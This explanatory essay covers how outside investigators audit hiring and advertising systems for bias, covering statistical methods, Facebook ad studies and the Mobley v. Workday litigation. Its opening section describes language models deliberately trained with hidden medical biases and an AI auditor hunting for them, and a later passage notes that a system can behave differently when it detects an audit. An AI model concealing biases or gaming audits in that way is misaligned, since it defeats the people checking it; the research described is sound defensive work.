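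Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) did this in *How to Train Your Model Organism* with versions of Llama 3.1 8B that answered multiple-choice medical questions. Some versions tended to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, some to choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and some to choose low doses for Asian patients. The study used 163 versions that had acquired the bias: 61 for race, 59 for gender and 43 for age.

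The auditor was another language model, Gemma 4 31B. It saw ten of the medical model's answers, could ask further questions, and then described any bias it found. A third model scored the description from 1 to 5. In some runs, the auditor also had one of three internal tools. *Honesty steering* pushes the medical model towards honest answers, a *Jacobian lens* lists words that the activations are making more likely, and a sparse autoencoder lists active features with a description of each.

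Racial bias was the easiest to find, and all three tools helped. Age bias was the hardest, and honesty steering lowered its average score by 0.21 points, so the auditor did worse with more information.

Two cases suggest why. When one model chose the lowest dose for an Asian patient, the Jacobian lens listed "Asians", "ethnicity", "dosage" and "smaller". The auditor correctly described a tendency to underdose, and its average score for that model rose from 3.44 to 4.44. In a model with the age bias, honesty steering produced a reply that mentioned lithium, a drug that was not in the case. The auditor then looked for a link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested the effect of the patient's age. Its average score for that model fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

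The models' written reasoning mentioned the planted bias in 79% of biased answers for race, 44% for gender and 9% for age. When working without internal tools, the auditor did better on biases that the reasoning mentioned more often. Written reasoning can therefore be a useful lead, but how much it reveals depends heavily on the bias. The race figure is far higher than in the hiring study, where the reasoning never mentioned race. One possible explanation is that medical questions sometimes give a model a respectable-sounding reason to mention ethnicity, such as genetic differences in how people process drugs.

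Planted biases may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Wang and colleagues found that the training method affected both the models' general abilities and how much the tools revealed. Without internal tools, the auditor used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns, so a more persistent one might have found more. Every model in the test had a planted bias, so the scores don't measure how often the auditor would accuse an unbiased model. Measuring that would require adding unbiased models to the test.

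## Testing a system whose code and data are withheld

Few outside investigators can change a model's activations, and many can't even submit a test case. Vendors and employers usually treat their code, training data and decision records as confidential, so auditors have to work out what they can prove with the access they have, and whether a court or regulator can compel more access.

### What each level of access can establish

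| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Apply for a job or buy an advert like any customer | Whether a group signal changes the result of the whole service | Whether the software, its settings or a person caused the change |
| Query access | Submit chosen inputs and read the outputs | The effect of an input on the output | How large the disparity is among real applicants |
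| Decision records | Compare outputs for real people, and their later outcomes if recorded | The size of the disparity, and sometimes error rates | The causal pathway, unless the auditor adds assumptions |
| Training data | Inspect the labels and the people in the sample | Label bias or a skewed sample | Whether the finished model reproduces the fault |
| Internals | Change activations or retrain the model | Which internal representations the output depends on | Whether that dependence affects ordinary cases |

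These levels of access can't be strictly ranked. An auditor with only query access can measure the effect of a name but not how many real applicants were denied a job because of it. Decision records show what happened to real applicants, but an auditor who has only those records can't isolate the name's effect.

Using a system as a member of the public is occasionally enough to reveal bias. In a case that Kim and Eisler cite, the tutoring company iTutorGroup used software that automatically rejected older applicants. One of them reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered an interview. The company settled with the EEOC in 2023 for $365,000. The second application made this an input-swap test with a single pair, which was informative only because the rule was absolute. Testing software that merely lowered older applicants' scores would have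 required many more pairs.

### Job adverts and the people who see them

Advertising platforms are easier to audit from outside than most systems, because anyone can buy an advert and the platform reports who saw it. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook adverts for different jobs and targeted the same audience each time. Facebook reported viewers' sex and location but not their race, so the researchers used voter records to build audiences with white people from some regions and Black people from others. They could then tell a viewer's race from their region.

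In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. To test whether viewers' reactions explained the skew, the researchers made some images almost transparent, so that software could detect them but people could not see them. Delivery was still skewed, which is good evidence that Facebook's automated image analysis contributed.

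Facebook could have replied that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. In 2021, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann designed an experiment to rule out this explanation. They ran paired adverts for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces had different proportions of men and women. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. Both adverts had the same audience and budget and ran at the same time, so who was online and what other advertisers were bidding should have affected them equally.

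Facebook showed the Domino's advert to a larger share of men than the Instacart advert. The researchers found similar differences on Facebook between two adverts for software engineers and between two for sales staff, but none on LinkedIn. Qualifications can't explain a gap between two adverts for nearly the same job. Without access to Facebook's data or model, the researchers could not tell whether Facebook had learned the pattern from users' clicks, the employers' names or something else.

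Both studies describe a system that Meta, Facebook's owner, has since changed. In June 2022 Meta settled a federal housing case that the Justice Department called its first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The settlement included a civil penalty, which Kim and Eisler give as $115,054. Meta also agreed to reduce differences between the people eligible to see a housing advert and the people who saw it, and extended the change to job and credit adverts. Imana and colleagues evaluated the new system in 2025 and found that it reduced those differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget bought less exposure. The settlement's terms depend on how often Meta displays an advert, not how many people see it, and a platform could meet them by showing the advert to fewer people in the favoured group.

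### When nobody recorded the applicants' group

A benchmark test needs each person's group, but many organisations don't record it. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask about race except for mortgages. Regulators and researchers often estimate it with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, which has three steps:

1. Look up what share of people with the applicant's surname belong to each race.
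2. Multiply each share by the proportion of that race's national population who live in the applicant's neighbourhood.
3. Divide each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant's neighbourhood contains two of every 10,000 Black Americans and one of every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying 40% by two and 60% by one gives 0.8 and 0.6, so the applicant has a 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or 57%, chance of being Black.

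Even accurate estimates of people's race can produce a wrong estimate of the disparity. Suppose the company in the invented hiring-screen example never recorded its applicants' groups but knows which of two districts each applicant lives in.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Share who belong to group A | 80% | 20% |
| Recommended | 285 (57%) | 240 (48%) |

The analyst could assign each applicant to their more likely group, which gives a gap of nine percentage points. Or they could count each northern applicant as 80% of a member of A and 20% of a member of B, and the reverse for each southern applicant. The estimated rates are then 55.2% and 49.8%, a gap of 5.4 points.

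Two different gaps could produce identical records. If the software treats the two groups alike within each district, the estimate of 5.4 points is correct, and assigning people to the more likely group exaggerates the gap. If it recommends 60% of group A and 45% of group B in both districts, as in the original example, the true gap is 15 points and both methods understate it.

Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues explained these errors in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019). For the weighted method,

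error in a group's rate = −(average covariance of membership and selection within districts) ÷ the group's share of applicants

The covariance is positive if members of the group do better than their neighbours. In the second case it is 0.024 for group A, so the error is −0.024 ÷ 0.5, or −4.8 percentage points, the difference between 55.2% and 60%. In a study of mortgage data, assigning people to the more likely race generally exaggerated disparities, while weighting tended to understate them.

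An analyst who doesn't know the covariance can report a range instead. Kallus, Xiaojie Mao and Angela Zhou worked out the narrowest range that the data alone can justify. In the north, the software recommended 285 people and only 100 applicants belong to group B, so at least 185 of those recommended belong to A, and all 285 might. The same reasoning for the south gives between 0 and 100 recommended people from A. Group A's overall rate could therefore be between 37% and 77%, and the gap could range from 31 points in favour of B to 49 points in favour of A.

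Better information about group narrows the range. If the districts were 96% and 4% group A, and the software still recommended 60% of A and 45% of B in each, the district totals alone would show that the gap was between about 6 and 22 points in favour of A. That would prove a disparity among these applicants without identifying any applicant's group. With weaker proxies, a lawyer who presents one precise figure is relying on an assumption about how people fare relative to their neighbours.

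### Choosing queries when each one costs money

Query access removes many of these difficulties, but companies may charge for queries or limit their number. An auditor who samples at random needs about 4,800 people from each group to estimate the gap between two selection rates near 50% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. Halving that margin of error requires four times as many people.

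Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduce the cost by using earlier answers to choose later queries. Their method, BAFA, estimates the difference between groups in *AUC*, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. It works as follows:

1. Query the system on a small sample that covers each group.
2. Train two smaller models that reproduce the answers so far to within a set tolerance. Make one show the largest possible gap between groups, and the other the smallest.
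3. Find the untested cases on which these two models disagree most, and query the system about those.
4. Repeat until the largest and smallest gaps are close together, and report the midpoint.

The table shows the average number of queries needed to bring the error below a given limit. *Stratified sampling* draws cases at random within each group.

| Task | Error limit | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
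|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Detecting hate speech | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Inferring occupation from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Inferring occupation from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The best result, a 41-fold saving, comes from a hate-speech model in which the researchers had planted a large bias, an AUC gap of about 0.14. The biography task is closer to a real audit because it used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as sold. The true gap in that task was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who guessed zero without submitting any queries would have been within 0.05 of it. Even an error of 0.02 is barely small enough to show that such a gap exists.

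The saving also depends on knowing when to stop querying. Hartmann and colleagues counted queries until the average error fell below the limit, but a real auditor can't measure that error without knowing the true gap. The auditor can use the range in step 4 instead, though it could miss the true gap if the small models imitate the system badly. In these experiments, they imitated it reliably only after roughly 500 to 750 queries. BAFA also assumes that the auditor has a pool of cases with known groups and correct answers, about 50,000 in each task.

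Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, concentrate on guarantees. An auditor who rebuilds the whole model from its answers learns far more than the question of fairness requires, and may end up with a copy of a trade secret. A *bias probe* learns only how the model's outputs for one group compare with its outputs for another, and in which kinds of case they differ most. The number of queries their algorithm needs grows no faster than

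n = [D + log(4/δ)] ÷ ε

where ε is the allowed error, δ is the accepted probability of exceeding it, and D measures how complicated the comparisons between groups can be. With a D of 10, an allowed error of 0.02 and a δ of 0.05, n is about 720, apart from a constant factor. Halving the allowed error only doubles n, whereas random sampling would need four times as many queries.

The guarantee requires the auditor to know what family of models the system belongs to. This is realistic for a simple credit score, but for a large language model D could be so large that the guarantee is useless. Ajarra and Basu also prove that choosing a limited set of these comparisons that would identify the underlying model is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Auditors can cite this result when companies refuse access because of trade secrets, though some models may still be easy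 to copy.

All of this relies on honest answers. An owner who recognises an audit can make the system behave differently during it, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests. Ajarra and Basu offer a version of their algorithm that still works if each answer has less than a 50% chance of being false, regardless of earlier answers, but an owner who controls every answer can exceed that limit. An audit is therefore more convincing if someone also checks its results against the system's decisions about real applicants in the same period.

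### Rankings with a secret formula

Sometimes an auditor can see the applicants' details and the order in which the software ranked them, but not the formula. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a test for this situation called *Condor*. It checks whether people with the same relevant features receive different ranks depending on their group:

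1. Predict each person's rank from the features, using a method flexible enough to fit curves, and subtract the prediction from the actual rank.
2. Predict group membership from the same features, and subtract that prediction too.
3. Measure the association between the two remainders with *distance correlation*, which is zero only if they are completely unrelated.

If the features account for the whole disparity, group membership and ranking should not be associated after controlling for those features. A remaining association suggests that group membership affects the ranking directly, or through something the features leave out.

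The same idea works with yes-or-no recommendations. In the invented screen, the software recommended 78% of applicants with experience, including 80% of those in group A and 75% of those in group B. It recommended 27% of applicants without experience, including 30% of those in group A and 25% of those in group B. Subtracting the overall rate for each level of experience leaves group A two to three points above zero and group B two to three points below. In the version of the screen that rewards team sport, this remaining association with group disappears once the analyst adds team sport to the features.

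Condor has the same weaknesses as other tests for direct effects, because its result depends on which features the auditor lists and which ones nobody recorded. It improves on an ordinary regression by not assuming that a person's rank changes in a straight line with each feature. But if the curves fit badly, part of a legitimate feature's effect can stay in the remainders and look like bias.

Ferrara also describes a test for groups that have equal outcomes but whose scores arise differently. It involves calculating how much each feature contributed to each person's score, then checking whether a classifier can predict the person's group from those contributions. This can reveal biases that cancel out, but a successful prediction doesn't prove unfairness. If group A has more experience and the software rewards experience, the contributions will differ even when rewarding experience is legitimate.

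### *Mobley v. Workday*

The largest legal test of whether outsiders can get such evidence began in 2023, when Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform without success. Kim and Eisler note that one rejection arrived in less than an hour. Workday says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits" (HCAMag, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). That would be a defence to a claim of disparate treatment, but a weaker one to a claim of disparate impact, because qualifications can be proxies for protected traits.

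In July 2024 the court accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 it let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. On 2 December 2025 it approved a plan for notifying possible members, according to a case summary by Charap and Houri. The group could be very large. HCAMag reports that applicants received about 1.1 billion rejections through the software in the relevant period.

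To prove disparate impact, the claimants need to know how the software treated different groups. On 29 May 2026, Laurel Beeler, the magistrate judge handling evidence in the case, ruled on what information they could have.

| Evidence requested | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias-testing data, code and results | Refused | Attorney-client privilege |
| Applicant data held for Workday's customers | Refused | Not under Workday's control |
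| Workday's own workforce and federal-contractor filings | Ordered | Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring |

*Attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The claimants argued that code and test results are technical facts, not communications. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that Beeler accepted that facts are not privileged but held that the lawyers' choice of which data to test, and how, could reveal their legal thinking. Workday had said that its lawyers chose the data, that the tests were mainly for obtaining legal advice, and that it never gave the results to a regulator.

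The claimants also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public fact sheet. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that Beeler rejected this argument because mentioning that tests exist is not the same as relying on them in court. If Workday later argues that its tests found no bias, it will probably have to reveal them. For now, neither side can use the tests, so their secrecy is not evidence that the results were bad.

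The ruling on applicant data depended on contracts. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) quotes the clause under which each customer owns "all right, title and interest" in its content. Workday stores the data but has no legal right to demand it, so the claimants have to ask the employers. Some employers had already answered subpoenas by telling the claimants to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate but did not order it.

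The filings she did order may be less useful than they seem. An employer's EEO-1 report lists its workforce by job category, sex and race, but not by age, which is what the collective action is about. It also doesn't give the number of people the software rejected. Beeler considered the filings relevant mainly to what Workday knew about possible disparities.

District judge Rita Lin let the order stand on 24 June, calling it "well-reasoned". Two days earlier, Lin had ruled on the claims themselves. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that claims under California law survived because Workday allegedly runs the software from its headquarters there. So did a claim that the software penalises signs of illness, such as medical leave, which would make them proxies for disability. Lin struck out a theory that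 Workday was liable as a direct employer, and a race claim by an Asian American applicant, because the claimants had not obtained permission to add them. Neither decision concerned the evidence.

In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law. Workday has since answered a fourth amended complaint and denied liability. In the rulings reported so far, the court has not decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

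The claimants have had other problems besides secrecy. In January, Lin (2026) criticised "troubling delays" and questioned whether their lawyers intended to commit the resources needed to gather the evidence. HR Dive reports that Workday lost one dispute over evidence, when Lin ordered it to list the customers that had switched on its AI features, including customers of a product that Workday wanted to exclude.

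### Whether secrecy defeats claimants

Many legal scholars think that algorithms make discrimination harder to prove, because companies conceal how they work and even developers may not understand them. Kim and Eisler call this backwards and give three reasons:

- An algorithm applies the same criteria to every applicant, which makes a disparity easier to detect than one produced by many managers' changing moods and habits.
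- Anyone with access can rerun it and compare it with alternative models.
- It is a single process, unlike a manager's mixture of stated criteria, prejudice, fatigue and office culture.

Kim and Eisler compare *Mobley* with *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*. In *Dukes*, the Supreme Court in 2011 refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together because it found no common practice behind the separate decisions of thousands of managers. In *Mobley*, by contrast, Lin described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy". They add that a black-box model may even hurt the defendant, since a company that can't explain its model will struggle to show that the model is necessary for the business.

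That argument is strong for a claimant who can run the model. Kim and Eisler accept that most can't, since applicants often don't know that software assessed them and see only their own result. They regard this as a lack of information, not a fault in the law. They treat objections such as trade secrecy as secondary because much algorithmic discrimination is never discovered.

*Mobley* suggests that the distinction between informational and legal problems is less clear. Once the claimants suspected discrimination, legal rules about privilege and control kept the most useful evidence from them, so their lack of information was also a legal problem. The single process may also be several, because Workday sells separate tools for matching skills, grading candidates and finding new ones, and each employer decides which to switch on.

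The claimants can still pursue their case despite the secrecy. They can seek the employers' records, and according to CDF Labor Law, Beeler reminded the parties that even imperfect statistics have "at least some probative value". But secrecy has made the case slower and more expensive, which may be enough to stop claimants with weaker backing from suing.

Kim and Eisler propose three reforms. The first would let civil rights groups send fictitious applications to hiring software and sue over the results, as courts already allow for housing. A federal court held in 2020 that using fictitious profiles for such research doesn't violate the main US computer-crime statute. The second reform would require employers to report the software's outcomes by group, and the third would give regulators a right to see those totals without the source code.

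Regulators could already obtain much of this, but the federal government has become less interested. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case and cited guidance on AI and adverse impact that has since disappeared.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain hiring software to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the impact ratios by sex and race, and notify applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't cover age or disability.

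In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites for the audit reports and notices to applicants that the law requires. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. The law applies only if software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A missing report may therefore mean that an employer uses no such software, considers itself exempt or is breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which.

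Enforcement has depended mostly on complaints, but applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know exists. The New York State Comptroller's office reported in December 2025 that the city had received two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

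A published audit may also cover less than readers expect. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarises an outside firm's analysis of a tool that grades candidates from A to D. The firm found no evidence of disparate impact. It analysed six months of applications to Workday itself for jobs in the New York area, including only the five job profiles with the most applications and excluding anyone who had not given their race or gender. At pymetrics, disparities varied so much between positions that five of them would have been a poor guide to the rest. Workday warns that results may differ for other employers, and takes no position on whether the law covers the tool.

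Compulsory audits could still weaken the kind of privilege that Workday relied on. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, warns that routine testing for regulators is harder to present as legal advice. It recommends keeping that testing separate from tests done to get legal advice. A company that follows this recommendation could publish a narrow audit and keep a more thorough one confidential.

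### Causal evidence in European courts

Under EU equality law, claimants need only establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, not prove everything that caused it. The defendant must then prove that there was no discrimination. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that if women earned less on average and nobody could tell how the employer set pay, the employer had to show that its pay system was not discriminatory. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that a rejected applicant has no right to see the employer's file, but that a refusal to disclose anything can count towards the presumption of discrimination. Withholding information is therefore riskier for an EU employer than relying on privilege has so far been for Workday.

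Causal evidence matters most when the defendant tries to justify a disparity. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) proposes that experts use an algorithm to draft a causal diagram from the data, then correct it with specialist knowledge. They would then sort the mediators into acceptable explanations and proxies, and calculate how much of the disparity comes through each pathway. A court would have to treat the result cautiously, because each side would probably bring its own diagram, and the choice of diagram can change the answer, as it did for COMPAS.

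Binkyte and colleagues worry that if nobody can trace how a system combines its variables, judges will rely instead on general expert opinion that it works well. They cite the American case *State v. Loomis*, in which a defendant challenged the use of COMPAS at sentencing. General accuracy is poor evidence that a system is unbiased, since it can be accurate overall and still be biased against one group. Their other American example, *State v. Pickett*, supports the worry less well, because the appeals court ordered the developer to let the defence examine its DNA software's code, even though an expert had estimated that the review would take eight and a half years.

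EU claimants have gained some access since then. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people subject to automated credit decisions are entitled to an explanation of how the system used their data. Under the same ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which decides what to disclose. But an explanation of one person's score doesn't show how a group fared. A proposed directive would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume a causal link, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

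In one European case, evidence from public use of a platform was enough for a finding of discrimination. The campaign group Global Witness, which had never seen Meta's code, bought job adverts on Facebook in the Netherlands and found that the platform showed some of them almost entirely to one sex. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded, in a ruling that is not legally binding, that Meta had discriminated by sex.
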